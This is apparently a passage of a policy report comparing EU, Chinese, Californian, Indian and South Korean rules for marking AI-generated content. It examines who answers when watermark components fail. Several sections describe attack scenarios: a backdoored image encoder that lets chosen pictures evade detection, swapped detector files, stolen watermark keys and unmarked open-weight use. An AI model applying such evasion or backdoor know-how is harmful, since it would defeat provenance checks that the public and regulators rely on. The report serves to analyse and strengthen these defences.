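A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. If an employee had secretly tampered with an encoder, the supplier could cite Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which most known defences failed. The claimant could reply that checking with a second encoder often worked, and a court might accept either argument.

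### Which components each law reaches

The entries below are the most likely readings, not settled law.

| Component | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 | AI Act, Articles 15 and 55 | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable image encoder | Probably, if sold with the code that runs it; unclear for parameters alone | No direct duty | Only within a high-risk system or systemic-risk model | Yes, if supplied commercially |
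| Hosted embedder | Through a downloaded app that depends on it | If a large enough cloud provider runs it | Probably not | Yes |
| Key service | Through a downloaded product that depends on it | If a large enough cloud provider runs it | Only within a high-risk system | Possibly, as a connected service |
| Detector | If downloaded; normally not if used through a website | If a large enough cloud provider runs it | Possibly, if police use it to assess evidence | Yes |
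| Free open-source software | Only lighter duties for stewards, unless the publisher makes money from it | No direct duty | Only if high-risk or part of a systemic-risk model | Not if non-commercial |

### Suppliers who tamper with their own products

Some of these provisions are written as if the attacker were an outsider. Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", and a flaw counts as actively exploited under the Cyber Resilience Act only if somebody used it "without permission of the system owner". If the watermark supplier plants a backdoor in a detector that it also hosts, the supplier is the system owner. A court could decide that the customers never authorised the tampering, but the wording is ambiguous.

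A supplier that deliberately sells a downloadable embedder with a backdoor would still break the Cyber Resilience Act, because it knows about an exploitable vulnerability. The violation would be hard to detect. The supplier writes the risk assessment and technical documentation itself, normally carries out its own conformity assessment, and then adds the CE mark that shows compliance, so its paperwork could look exactly like an honest supplier's.

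There is a good argument that the law already deals with this through the companies that buy components. Article 13(5) of the Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence, or reasonable checks, so that third-party components "do not compromise the cybersecurity of the product". This duty covers even free open-source components that are not themselves subject to the Act. The checks should match the risk, and since one bad encoder can hide every card from detection, the app maker could hardly justify using an encoder without checking it.

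The recitals suggest four kinds of check and call for "one or more" of them. The app maker could look for a CE mark, review the component's history of security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities, or run additional security tests. A tampered encoder could pass the first three if its supplier had completed the paperwork, released regular updates and kept the backdoor secret, and ordinary security tests would probably miss the backdoor too.

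The March draft made this weakness clearer. In it, the European Commission treated third-party components as inputs whose "external properties must be verified upon integration", but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that external checks cannot reveal every backdoor. A regulator could still read "additional security tests" as requiring a second encoder for a component this important, which would be reasonable wherever a compatible one is available.

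Due diligence should therefore work well against known flaws, abandoned libraries and altered downloads, especially if the app maker also checks signatures. These problems are probably more common than a dishonest supplier, so the contrary reading holds for much of the everyday risk. Due diligence is much weaker against deliberate tampering before the supplier signs the file. An app maker could carry out every suggested check and still have a detector that misses the attacker's pictures.

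If the app maker finds a backdoor, the Act requires it to fix the problem and report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, which could be the firm that planted the backdoor. The app maker can also voluntarily report the flaw to a national response team or ENISA, which must protect the information in the report.

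## What China, the United States, India and South Korea require

Outside Europe, the greeting-card app maker would face marking rules that rely on different parts of the pipeline. China relies mainly on a label in each file's metadata, while California requires a hidden mark that is very hard to remove. India requires a visible label and a permanent identifier, and South Korea mainly requires companies to tell users that AI made the content. None of these laws specifically protects watermark keys, embedders or image encoders, but they affect how many of those components a company needs and who is likely to notice when one fails.

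### China's visible and hidden labels

Two Chinese texts took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued jointly with three other government bodies, sets out who must label content. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) is a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, that specifies the labels. The standard applies to anyone who offers AI generation to the public, including through a programming interface, so it covers the app maker.

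Services whose output might mislead the public must add a visible label. On an image, the label is short text at an edge or corner, with a height of at least 5% of the image's shortest side, or about 51 pixels on a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm of "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short). A customer can ask for an image without the visible label. The service may agree if its user agreement explains the customer's responsibilities and it keeps, for at least six months, a log of who received the image.

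The hidden label is a line of text in the file's metadata. It records that AI generated the content and includes the provider's name or code and a number unique to that item. The measures encourage providers to add a watermark too, and the standard permits but does not require one. An app maker can therefore comply without an embedder or a watermark key.

Platforms must check the metadata of what users upload. If the metadata clearly identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells readers so. If the platform finds no hidden label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform tells readers that it may be AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells readers that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

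Suppose 1,000 AI-generated greeting cards reach a platform after messaging apps have stripped the metadata from 600 of them. The platform labels the other 400 as AI-generated. If users declare one in five of the stripped cards, another 120 get the weaker notice. The platform can label the remaining 480 only if it finds other traces of AI generation. A watermark could be such a trace, but the measures do not require platforms to run any company's watermark detector.

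App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI and, if so, verify their labelling materials. The measures do not describe a technical test, so a store could approve an app with faulty labelling if its documents are well written.

### Protecting the Chinese metadata label

A plain text label is easy to read and write, so somebody could add a false one to a genuine photograph. The measures require platforms to act on the label but not to verify who wrote it. The standard reserves a field for information that protects the label's integrity, but providers can leave it empty.

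The standard's example of that field describes a digital signature, but the value shown is 160 bits long, which is the length of a SHA-1 hash and shorter than common digital signatures. If the value is only a hash, anyone who changes the label can calculate a new hash to match.

A later technical guide offers better protection. China's cybersecurity standards committee adopted it on 28 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* (2025). The guide describes how to sign the label and bind it to the content with a cryptographic hash or a fingerprint. Without this binding, a signed label would remain valid if somebody copied it to another picture. The format has separate fields for security data that anyone can verify and data that only selected parties can verify. The guide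 supplements the mandatory standard, which still leaves the protective field optional.

Even with a proper signature, a cryptographic hash no longer matches once a platform compresses the picture, and a fingerprint can match the wrong picture. Platforms must add their own name and content number to the metadata. If the app maker's signature covers those fields, a platform's lawful update will invalidate it, so the app maker has to leave them out of the signed data.

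The measures also forbid any organisation or person to "maliciously delete, tamper with, forge, or conceal" the labels, or to provide tools or services for doing so. The measures set no fines of their own, and authorities punish violations under other laws and regulations.

### California's hidden disclosure

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and has since changed much of it. AB 853 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025) moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms, model hosts and camera makers. Two more amendments became law on 30 September 2026. SB 1000 (text at CalMatters, 2026) rewrote the developers' duties and took effect immediately. AB 2713 revised the platform duties, which start on 1 January 2027.

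The Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, which could bring in many smaller systems (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Legislation*, 2026). The Act now applies to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The model firm in the greeting-card case would probably qualify if the public can use its model there. The app maker might qualify too, because it built the system customers use, and it also has duties as a licensee of the model. The watermark supplier would normally fall outside the Act because it makes no generative system.

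Developers must put a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video, but text is exempt. The disclosure must convey the developer's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The earlier wording, preserved in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, covered only removal. All of these requirements apply only as far as technically feasible.

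The Act does not require a watermark by name, but a company that used only ordinary metadata would struggle to call its disclosure "extraordinarily difficult to remove." Watermarks have limits too, and in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the bill's author acknowledges that some marking methods cannot yet withstand deliberate attacks or certain file changes. Whether a particular mark meets the standard will therefore depend on what a court considers feasible.

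A watermark doesn't have to hold all the required information, because the disclosure can link to a permanent website that contains it. The 136-bit message in the partner version of SynthID could hold an identifier for such a link. The website then becomes part of the pipeline, and an intruder who changed the page could make every disclosure linked to it show the wrong developer or date, even if the watermark was intact. The Act requires the website to be permanent but sets no specific security rules for it.

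The version information could help investigators, because if an update to the card app weakened the watermark without destroying it, the affected cards might all show the same version. But the requirement covers the version of the generative AI system, so a company could change a separate embedder without changing the version number. If the embedder stopped working entirely, investigators might have no disclosure to read.

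SB 1000 also removed the duty to offer users a visible label. The bill's author had argued that visible labels lead people to assume that unlabelled content is authentic. China and India, by contrast, require visible labels in many cases.

### California's public checking tool

Developers must offer the public a free "disclosure verification tool" for checking images, audio and video from their systems. The tool must accept uploads and web links and support an interface for other software. A developer can instead direct users to another company's tool if that tool complies with the Act, can read the developer's disclosures, and is easy to reach from the developer's system.

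This right to test is stronger than a company's voluntary preview. A newspaper could make several hundred cards, edit them in ordinary ways, measure how often the tool recognises them, and repeat the test after each update. The Act requires developers to collect feedback about the tool's effectiveness and use relevant feedback in any attempt to improve it, but sets no minimum accuracy or testing schedule.

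Besides helping people remove watermarks, public access could let someone scan a person's public posts to learn when that person relies on AI, as *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* warns. The paper discusses text, which the Californian tool does not cover, but the same risk can arise with pictures.

The Act lets developers place reasonable limits on access to the tool to prevent its malicious use or to protect the security or integrity of the generative AI system. A limit on how many pictures each account can check would probably qualify. A developer could misuse this exception to avoid embarrassing tests, although the limits would still have to be reasonable.

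The Act also protects people who use the tool. The tool generally may not reveal personal information it finds in a file, and the developer may retain personal information collected from users or their files only as far as the Act makes strictly necessary. This retention limit could make it harder to investigate repeated probing of the tool.

### Licensees, model hosts and cameras in California

AB 853 kept the rule that developers had to require licensees, by licence, to keep the hidden disclosure working. A developer who learned that a licensee had disabled it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. SB 1000 replaced this with a new procedure for violations and a duty to tell licensees about their obligations.

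If the model firm knows that the app maker has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the firm has 72 hours to end the app maker's authorisation or notify it of the violation. Once notified, the app maker must repair the system or stop using it, and report its choice within 96 hours. If it does not report, or admits that it has done neither, the model firm must inform the state's Attorney General.

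The two periods add up to seven days. An app that produces 10,000 cards a day could produce up to 70,000 unmarked cards between the model firm's discovery and the reporting deadline. The total could be much larger, because the seven days begin only when the firm discovers the failure, and SB 1000 does not require it to monitor its licensees.

From 1 January 2027, websites that host downloadable models must not knowingly offer a generative AI system that fails to place the required disclosures. This rule covers open-weight models at the point of download, which EU marking rules do not. It applies only when the host knows that a system doesn't comply, and a host may struggle to tell when the embedder is a separate program that users can leave out.

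The hosting rule also concerns how a system marks its output, not whether every accompanying file is intact. If a host offered a model with a working starting-noise watermark but a tampered image encoder, new pictures would still carry the watermark. The host might therefore comply even though a detector that used the encoder would miss some of those pictures, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

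California's AB 853 requires camera makers to ensure that devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 embed a hidden disclosure by default. The disclosure must include the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time. The duty applies only as far as it is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. AB 853 does not specifically prohibit cameras from signing imported pictures, as a flaw allowed the Nikon Z6III to do.

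### Californian platforms and penalties

AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026) requires large platforms to detect provenance data and show users what it reveals about a file's origin. Provenance data describes where content came from and how people or software changed it. The rule covers social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. As far as technically feasible, these platforms must not knowingly strip the data or its digital signatures.

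This closes part of the distribution gap in the EU's marking rules, which only encourage platforms to preserve marks. But platforms can ignore data that is not compatible with a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. Signed C2PA metadata would most likely qualify for protection, while a company's private watermark probably would not unless it points to a record in a recognised format.

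AB 2713 also contains a small safeguard against forgery. If a platform lets users inspect a record by downloading it, the format must make the record difficult to attach to unrelated content. Platforms can avoid this requirement by displaying the record or linking to it instead.

The Act sets a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for developers, large platforms and camera makers, so a 30-day failure could cost a developer $150,000. The daily rule does not mention model hosts or licensees. The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. There is no separate penalty for losing a key or using a tampered component.

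### Federal guidance in the United States

US federal agencies have published advice on marking AI content, but companies are not legally required to follow it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) reviews technical ways to make the origin of digital content more transparent, and an app maker could use it to choose among them.

The US National Security Agency and foreign partners issued guidance on Content Credentials, C2PA's signed records, in January 2025. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the same guidance for businesses and governments. The guidance warns that traditional ways of verifying media may miss AI-assisted manipulation. Customers could make this advice binding by writing it into contracts. For example, a newspaper could require its picture supplier to use signed metadata.

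### India's permanent identifiers

India regulates synthetic content through its rules for online intermediaries, which are services that handle other people's content or let users create their own. The government published amendments to these rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. On 26 February, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) corrected the amendments, including a reference to criminal law, in its *Corrigenda* (2026).

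The amendments cover audio, images and video that look or sound real and could pass for a real person or event, but not text. A cartoon fox on a greeting card would probably not be covered, but a realistic picture of a politician holding the fox would be. The exceptions include routine editing and good-faith design work that does not create a false document, according to BestMediaInfo's *Govt notifies AI content rules*. An app maker may therefore find it simpler to mark every card than to judge each one.

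Services that let people create or share lawful synthetic content must label it prominently. They must also embed "permanent metadata" or use another technical method to show the content's origin, as the law firm JSA (2026) explains. The metadata or other method must include, as far as technically feasible, a unique identifier for the computer resource that created or changed the content. The identifier points to the service's system, not necessarily to the customer.

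Ordinary metadata is not permanent. The amendments permit another method, so a service could use a watermark, but they do not require one. They also forbid services from allowing the label or embedded data to be removed, suppressed or modified. On a natural reading, a social network that automatically strips this metadata from uploads would violate the rule, although it could argue that preserving the metadata was not technically feasible.

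Large social media companies must also ask users before publication whether content is synthetic, use reasonable technical measures to check the answer, and label the content if either the answer or the check shows that it is. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* notes that these measures can include automated tools. The rule does not specify a watermark detector, so a platform could rely on software that estimates from the content's appearance whether it is synthetic.

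A company that fails to meet these duties may be considered to lack due diligence, according to Mondaq's *IT Intermediary Rules Amended*. Indian law generally protects intermediaries from liability for users' content only if they exercise due diligence, so the company could lose that protection. Losing it might cost a large social network far more than a fixed fine, but may be a weaker threat to a card app whose users rarely publish anything harmful.

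India's government has also introduced detection tools called Saakshya and AI Vishleshak (IANS, *India Tightens Deepfake Rules*, 2026). The amendments do not require companies to offer the public a detector for their own marks.

In August 2026, the ministry was considering a separate rule that would require intermediaries to follow its advisories, codes of practice and guidelines, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). If the government adopted it, the ministry could require intermediaries to protect identifiers or signing keys by issuing an advisory, without amending the IT Rules each time.

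### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. In the version published a year earlier, Article 31 requires companies that offer generative AI, or products built on it, to indicate that AI generated the output. For realistic artificial sound, images and video, they must provide a notice or label that users can clearly recognise. For artistic works, they can choose a form that does not interfere with people's enjoyment of the work.

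The duty covers AI developers and companies that build services on their models, so the greeting-card app maker cannot leave it entirely to the model's developer. The Act does not require a mark that survives copying or editing. A clear label could satisfy the basic duty without a watermark key, signing certificate or detector, although the Act leaves details to a government decree.

The responsible ministry can investigate a violation and order the company to correct it. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. These provisions come from the 2025 text, so later amendments could change the duties or penalties.

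### The rules compared

| Question | China | California | India | South Korea (2025 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark content? | Services that generate content for the public | Producers of publicly accessible generative AI systems; camera makers from 2028 | Services that let users create or share realistic synthetic audio, images or video | Companies that offer generative AI or products built on it |
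| Must the mark resist removal? | No technical minimum, but malicious removal and forgery are illegal | Yes, as far as technically feasible | Metadata must be permanent, or another method used, as far as technically feasible | No specific requirement |
| Are keys and components protected? | Optional signatures for metadata; no specific rule for watermark components | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
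| Who may test the detector? | No public watermark detector required; anyone can read the metadata | The public, subject to reasonable limits | No public detector required | No public detector required |
| What follows a failure? | Penalties under other laws | $5,000 per violation, counted daily for most regulated companies | Possible loss of protection from liability for users' content | An order to correct the failure, then a possible fine |

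### A durable mark needs more trusted components

China's compulsory metadata label depends on fewer components than California's hidden disclosure. Reading the label requires no secret key or neural network, so a tampered image encoder cannot affect the result. But the label is easily lost, and anyone can forge it unless the provider signs it properly and the platform checks the signature.

California requires a mark that is hard to remove, which pushes companies towards watermarks. These can survive a screenshot, but they add an embedder, a detector and usually a secret key. If somebody replaced the encoder in the greeting-card detector, a Chinese platform could still label an original card from its metadata. The Californian tool might still recognise that card from its signed record, but it would miss a screenshot that contained only the watermark. California's stricter rule therefore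 protects better against marks being lost in everyday use, but it makes securing the watermarking components more important.

### Public testing makes broad failures easier to find

California gives the public a checking tool, so outsiders can find a problem before the developer announces it. A journalist who finds that the tool misses every new card can report this without knowing whether the embedder, key or encoder has failed. In China and India, much of the checking happens inside platforms, and users may notice only that a label is missing.

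The Californian approach works best at exposing failures that affect many ordinary pictures. It would probably not expose a backdoor that hides only an attacker's chosen images. If many small app makers sent their users to the same third-party tool, they would share its faults, but more people could notice those faults.

### Responsibility for a dishonest supplier

Suppose the watermark supplier deliberately sells an embedder that leaves some cards unmarked. The supplier normally has no duty under California's AI Transparency Act because it does not produce a generative AI system. The app maker may be liable if it counts as a developer, and it would have to recover its losses through its contract or other laws. The licensing rules offer little help because they cover model firms and their customers, not companies that sell separate watermarking tools.

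China's ban on malicious tampering applies to any organisation or person, so it might cover the supplier directly. Authorities would have to show that the sabotage counted as removing or concealing a label covered by the measures, which is less certain for an optional watermark than for compulsory metadata. They would also need evidence of malice, so the ban would not cover an accidental fault in the same embedder, even if it left just as many cards unmarked.

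## Pipeline failures the rules leave uncovered, and proposals to cover them

Under EU marking rules, the maker of a greeting-card app is responsible for nearly every failure of the app's watermark, although other firms supply most of the parts. This works fairly well when a detector makes mistakes that anyone can see, but badly when somebody tampers with a component. It also does not cover a hobbyist who runs an open-weight model without marking its output.

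The table shows how EU law applies to five failures. In all but the last, customers install the app on their phones, and its pictures carry a starting-noise watermark. The model firm supplies the image encoder. The watermark supplier has 30 employees and runs the detector on a website. The app maker has signed the code of practice, but the supplier has not. Several entries give the most likely reading of rules that no court has tested.

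| Failure | Main duty | Who answers | Would anyone notice? | Must anyone report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder tampered with before delivery | Reliable detection under Article 50(2); possibly the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 | The app maker; possibly the model firm from December 2027 | Probably not | Only if a manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting the flaw |
| Encoder swapped after approval | Article 50(2) and the code's rule on the detector's integrity | The app maker | Yes if detection collapses, but not if only chosen pictures escape | Probably not, because the supplier is small and its detector is a website |
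| Watermark key leaked | No specific marking rule; reliability under Article 50(2), arguably | The app maker | Only when somebody disputes a forgery | Probably, to a national response team, ENISA and affected users |
| Detector gives wrong answers by mistake | Article 50(2) and the code's rules on testing and correction | The app maker | Probably for pictures, less often for text | No |
| Open-weight model run at home with marking switched off | None | Nobody | No | No |

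### An encoder altered before or after approval

Suppose an employee of the model firm plants a backdoor in the encoder before the firm signs the file. The watermark supplier installs the signed file, and the detector passes all the app maker's tests because only specially prepared pictures evade it. A newspaper that checks one of those pictures finds no watermark, just as it would with a genuine photograph.

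A regulator would question the app maker rather than the model firm. Even if the Cyber Resilience Act covers the encoder, its reporting duties start only when a manufacturer learns of a problem, and here nobody has noticed one.

Suppose the encoder was sound when the app maker approved it in September, but an intruder replaced it on the supplier's server in October. The code protects the integrity of detectors that accept uploads, but the supplier is not a signatory, so the app maker has to obtain that protection through its contract. If the new file ruins detection for every card, the next person who tests a few cards will notice. But somebody would have to compare the file's hash with the approved file's hash to detect a change that hides only chosen pictures from the detector.

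Neither NIS2 nor the Cyber Resilience Act would normally make such a small supplier report an attack on a website detector. The supplier could discover the intrusion and restore the original file without telling anyone, unless its contract required a warning.

### A stolen watermark key

A thief copies the watermark key from the app maker's server and uses it to mark a real photograph of a flood. The detector then attributes the photograph to the app, although every component works as designed.

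Article 50(2) covers the output of the app maker's AI system, which does not include the flood photograph. A regulator could still argue that detection has become unreliable because it no longer distinguishes the app's pictures from other people's. The code by Bontcheva and colleagues also requires signatories to measure how well their system detects tampering with a mark to misrepresent the content's origin. After the theft, the watermark alone cannot show whether any given picture has been tampered with in this way.

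The reporting rules are more useful here. Because customers install the app, its maker would probably have to report the theft under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the warning might never reach the newspaper that checked the flood photograph. If the app ran only in a browser, its maker would normally not have even this duty.

### A detector that gives wrong answers

The marking rules deal best with ordinary mistakes. Suppose an update sets the detection threshold too low and raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. Members of the public can test the detector with their own photographs, and signatories must follow up on and correct "substantiated compliance shortcomings" that outsiders report.

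The correction helps only people who use the detector afterwards. If the fault lasts ten days and users check 2,000 pictures a day, of which 95% are unmarked, the detector produces 190 false flags over that time instead of 19. The code does not require anyone to tell the people who received those flags that they may be wrong. The supplier could not repeat the checks, because the code calls for deleting each picture immediately afterwards. A user who still has the picture can submit it again, but will do so only if they have reason to doubt the first answer.

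The human rights organisation WITNESS reproduced parts of the code's March draft in its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice*. That draft would have committed signatories to tracking how detection deteriorated in real use and periodically re-evaluating their thresholds. The final code keeps regular testing but drops this more specific duty, so finding a bad threshold may depend on a complaint.

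### An open-weight model with marking switched off

If a hobbyist downloads an open-weight image model and runs it at home without the watermarking step, neither the hobbyist nor the model's publisher has a duty to mark the pictures, although a company that left out the step in a commercial app would break the law.

Nobody checking for watermarks would notice the hobbyist's pictures, because ordinary photographs have no watermark either. California's rule for model hosts would also rarely help, because the hobbyist leaves out the marking step only after downloading the model.

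### The company with the duty often lacks the evidence

*Watermarking* (2026) describes Article 50(2) as a provider's duty "at the system-output layer". That description fits failures that are visible in the output, such as an app that stops marking its pictures, but not tampering with the image encoder, which only the detector uses. An inspector could examine every picture the app has made without finding any sign of that tampering.

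The firms that could find such evidence are the model firm and the watermark supplier, which Article 50(2) does not directly bind, as the European Commission confirms. The supplier is not obliged to sign the code, but if it did, the commitments would apply to its marking and detection product, including the commitment to protect the detector's integrity.

Regulators also lack a common measure of good performance. In March, *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) warned that without harmonised standards for output, providers had no clear way to comply. Under the final code, signatories test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, so two companies can report good results that aren't comparable.

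### What the proposals could prevent

Liu and colleagues propose securing the encoder, Nemecek and colleagues propose letting outsiders check text watermarks, and WITNESS proposes marking in open-weight models, public reporting, and better records of how content was made. Many of the objections come from Google's *Response to the Second Draft of Art.50 Code of Practice*. Google operates SynthID, so it has direct experience and a commercial interest. It later signed the final code, which had dropped some of the provisions it opposed.

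| Proposal | What it would do about the five failures | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted training or supervision of encoders (Liu and colleagues) | Prevent much tampering before delivery | Cost, and dependence on one trainer |
| Hash checks (Liu and colleagues) | Expose a swap after approval | They do not show that the original was sound |
| Matched outputs and detection scores (Nemecek and colleagues) | Expose wrong answers | Scores can help attackers |
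| Disclosed configuration (Nemecek and colleagues) | Explain some missed detections | Trade secrets |
| Accredited audits (Nemecek and colleagues) | Make key theft less likely and sometimes expose a swap | Cost, and no accredited auditor exists |
| Shared test protocol (Nemecek and colleagues) | Make wrong answers easier to prove | Fixed tests can become outdated |
| Interoperable detection (Nemecek and colleagues) | Prevent none of them, but make checking easier | A wider target for attackers |
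| Stronger provenance chains (WITNESS) | Help people prove that a photograph is genuine after a key theft | Privacy |
| Marking built into open-weight models (WITNESS) | Stop casual unmarked use, but not determined removal | Legal scope and technical limits |
| Public reporting (WITNESS) | Expose wrong answers that operators already know about | Cost, and publicity for weaknesses |

### Who could be trusted to train an encoder

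Liu and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties train the encoders, or that regulators supervise the whole training process. Either could stop an employee of the model firm from planting a backdoor. A supervisor would also have to check the random numbers used in training, because a dishonest trainer could hide a backdoor in them.

Trusted training would be hard to organise. An encoder has to match the image model's decoder, so the trainer would need access to each firm's private files, or many firms would have to adopt a common design. A mistake in a common design would affect every firm that used it. Suppose 20 firms each have a 1% chance per year of using a faulty encoder. If their risks are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one firm is affected, but almost no chance that all are. If they share one encoder with the same 1% risk, there is a 1% chance that all 20 are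 affected at once.

Google made a similar argument against the March draft's condition that suppliers of marking technology also follow the code. It warned that reliance on a few techniques would make any defect more damaging, and that smaller providers could not afford to develop their own. Dropping the condition kept the market open, but it left the watermark supplier in the example with no obligation to promise to protect its detector. Requiring suppliers to meet a short list of security duties would have been a smaller barrier than requiring them to follow the whole code.

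Google also compared putting these duties on watermark developers to regulating microchip makers under the rules for AI models. The comparison is weak for an encoder, because a chip can run any model, whereas the encoder directly affects whether the detector finds a watermark.

A trusted organisation might be more useful if it provided a second encoder rather than the only one. The supplier could run both so that no single trainer would control the result, although each check would take more computation. Because some prepared pictures can evade both encoders, Liu and colleagues also recommend training encoders to withstand small changes to pictures and making weaknesses less likely to carry over between encoders.

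The proposal for hash checks is much easier to defend. A hash takes very little computation and does not reveal the encoder's contents, so even a small developer could publish one. Combined with hardware attestation, hash checks would expose the October swap but not the employee's backdoor.

A rule that mentioned only image encoders could soon be out of date, because Liu and colleagues point to newer image models that work directly on pixels and have no encoder. This supports Google's general argument for flexible rules, but a rule could instead require hashes for every file a detector depends on.

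### Letting outsiders measure a detector

Nemecek and colleagues want operators to release matched outputs, meaning answers from the same model with and without the watermark. They also want detectors to report a score and the thresholds that turn it into a verdict. Researchers could then measure error rates on Claude or Gemini, including how often the detector flags human writing that the model has only edited. Producing matched outputs takes little more than a change of settings, so Nemecek and colleagues think operators are choosing not to release them.

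Google objected that public detectors give attackers something to probe, especially if they also reveal their confidence levels and methods. It wanted detection tools to be voluntary, or at least limited to a simple "detected" or "not detected". The final code still requires detectors but does not require them to show confidence scores.

The objection is strong for scores, because an attacker can learn about a detector from small differences between them. WITNESS's *Comments regarding the EU AI Act's First Draft Code of Practice* go too far by rejecting security concerns as a reason to limit access. Nemecek and colleagues offer a better compromise, in which accredited organisations receive scores and everyone else receives only a verdict. Somebody would still have to decide which organisations qualify.

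Secrecy is harder to justify for a text watermark's general settings. Nemecek and colleagues want operators to disclose how strongly they apply the watermark, whether they switch it off for very predictable text, and how much of their output this leaves unmarked. They argue that these settings reveal nothing about the key and that successful removal methods do not rely on them. Google has already published the SynthID-Text method, so there is less left to protect. The case for secrecy is stronger for image watermarks, where the embedder and detector are themselves secret.

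Nemecek and colleagues overstate one legal reason for this disclosure by treating computer code as subject to the same marking duty as other text. The Commission's guidelines exempt source code. The disclosure would still matter for other predictable writing, such as short factual answers, where a reader might otherwise take a missing watermark as evidence of human authorship.

### Audits and a common test

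An auditor with access to an operator's systems could find out how many watermark keys exist, whether each customer has a separate one, how often the operator replaces them and who can copy them. If the auditor found that every engineer could download the app maker's key, the app maker could fix this before anyone stole the key.

Audits are less effective against a temporary swap. If an auditor makes one unannounced visit at a random time in each 90-day period, an encoder that an intruder installs for nine days has a 10% chance of being in place during the visit. Even then, the auditor would have to compare hashes or run a second encoder to detect the swap. Continuous records of the detector's files would therefore reveal more swaps than frequent visits.

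No organisation is accredited yet to carry out these audits, which could be expensive for a small app maker. Google wanted the code's testing, documentation and monitoring duties removed or made optional because it thought they went beyond the AI Act. It argued that extra testing rules are unnecessary because providers must already use good techniques. But even if providers are required to use a reliable watermark, someone still has to check whether the one they chose is reliable.

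Cost is a better argument for adjusting audits to a company's size. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code already eases costs for smaller providers by letting those with fewer than a million monthly users charge heavy users of a costly detector. To limit audit costs, one audit of the watermark supplier could serve all of its customers, so each app maker would not have to commission its own.

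*Who Gets Flagged?* (2026), an earlier paper by Nemecek and others, argues that regulators could extend existing AI audits to watermarks without creating a new system. The paper criticises the EU and Chinese rules for not requiring separate results for different languages, cultures or groups of people. An average can hide large differences. If a detector catches 60% of marked texts in English but 20% in another language, and 90% of the marked texts are in English, the overall figure is 56%. The paper also cites tests in 11 languages that found uneven detection and text quality.

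A shared protocol would specify the languages, passage lengths, attacks and false positive rate for each test. An operator can now choose long English essays and report a much better result than it would get on short texts. Google wanted the code's metrics to be only examples and argued that no machine-learning system can guarantee resistance to attack. That argument is a good reason not to demand perfect scores, but regulators could still require every operator to use the same tests. The protocol would need regular updates, or companies could tune their watermarks to the known tests.

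The Commission can set binding common rules if the code proves inadequate, according to Nemecek and colleagues. It has already judged the code adequate, so it is unlikely to set them soon.

### Connecting the detectors

The proposal for interoperable detection is closest to becoming a requirement, because the code's signatories have to connect their detectors by February 2027. The code therefore specifies part of what Nemecek and colleagues ask for, contrary to their claim that it specifies none of it, but it does not require the scores and stated error rates they want from a shared interface.

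IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, expects outside developers to build tools that check images automatically. Easier checking also creates more chances for error. If a newspaper's software queried 20 detectors that err independently, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, an unmarked picture would have about a 2% chance of triggering at least one. The software would need to show which company's detector flagged the picture and how reliable that detector is.

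WITNESS prefers a decentralised system that platforms can build into their own services, because people are unlikely to leave an app to check a picture on a central website. Google worries that shared systems could expose trade secrets and weaken security. Companies can avoid some of this risk by sharing only an interface for sending queries and receiving results, while each keeps its own detector and keys.

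### Marking open-weight models during training

WITNESS wants developers of open-weight models to build marking into the model's parameters during training. Anyone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose) would preserve the mark where possible. Model-sharing sites would either check that the models they host still have a mark or add one. The first draft of the code included marking by developers, but the final version only encourages it.

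Building the watermark into the model's parameters would make it harder for hobbyists to avoid, because removing it takes more skill than skipping a separate marking step. WITNESS accepts that further training or merging models can still weaken current watermarks, but argues that even an imperfect barrier makes avoiding them harder.

Google's main objection is that Article 50(2) applies to AI systems, not models. WITNESS answers that systems can comply only if the model they are built on is marked. That is a good reason to change the law, but a weak argument for reading the current law as covering models. Google also considers marks built into models less robust and more harmful to quality, and fears that app makers would rely on them too heavily.

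The cost of marking models would fall more heavily on volunteers than on large companies. A large company could plan for marking before it trains a model, while a volunteer might have to repeat training they could barely afford the first time. Limiting the duty to large developers and exempting models already published would avoid the heaviest costs, but it would leave many existing models unmarked for years.

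### Recording how content was made without identifying people

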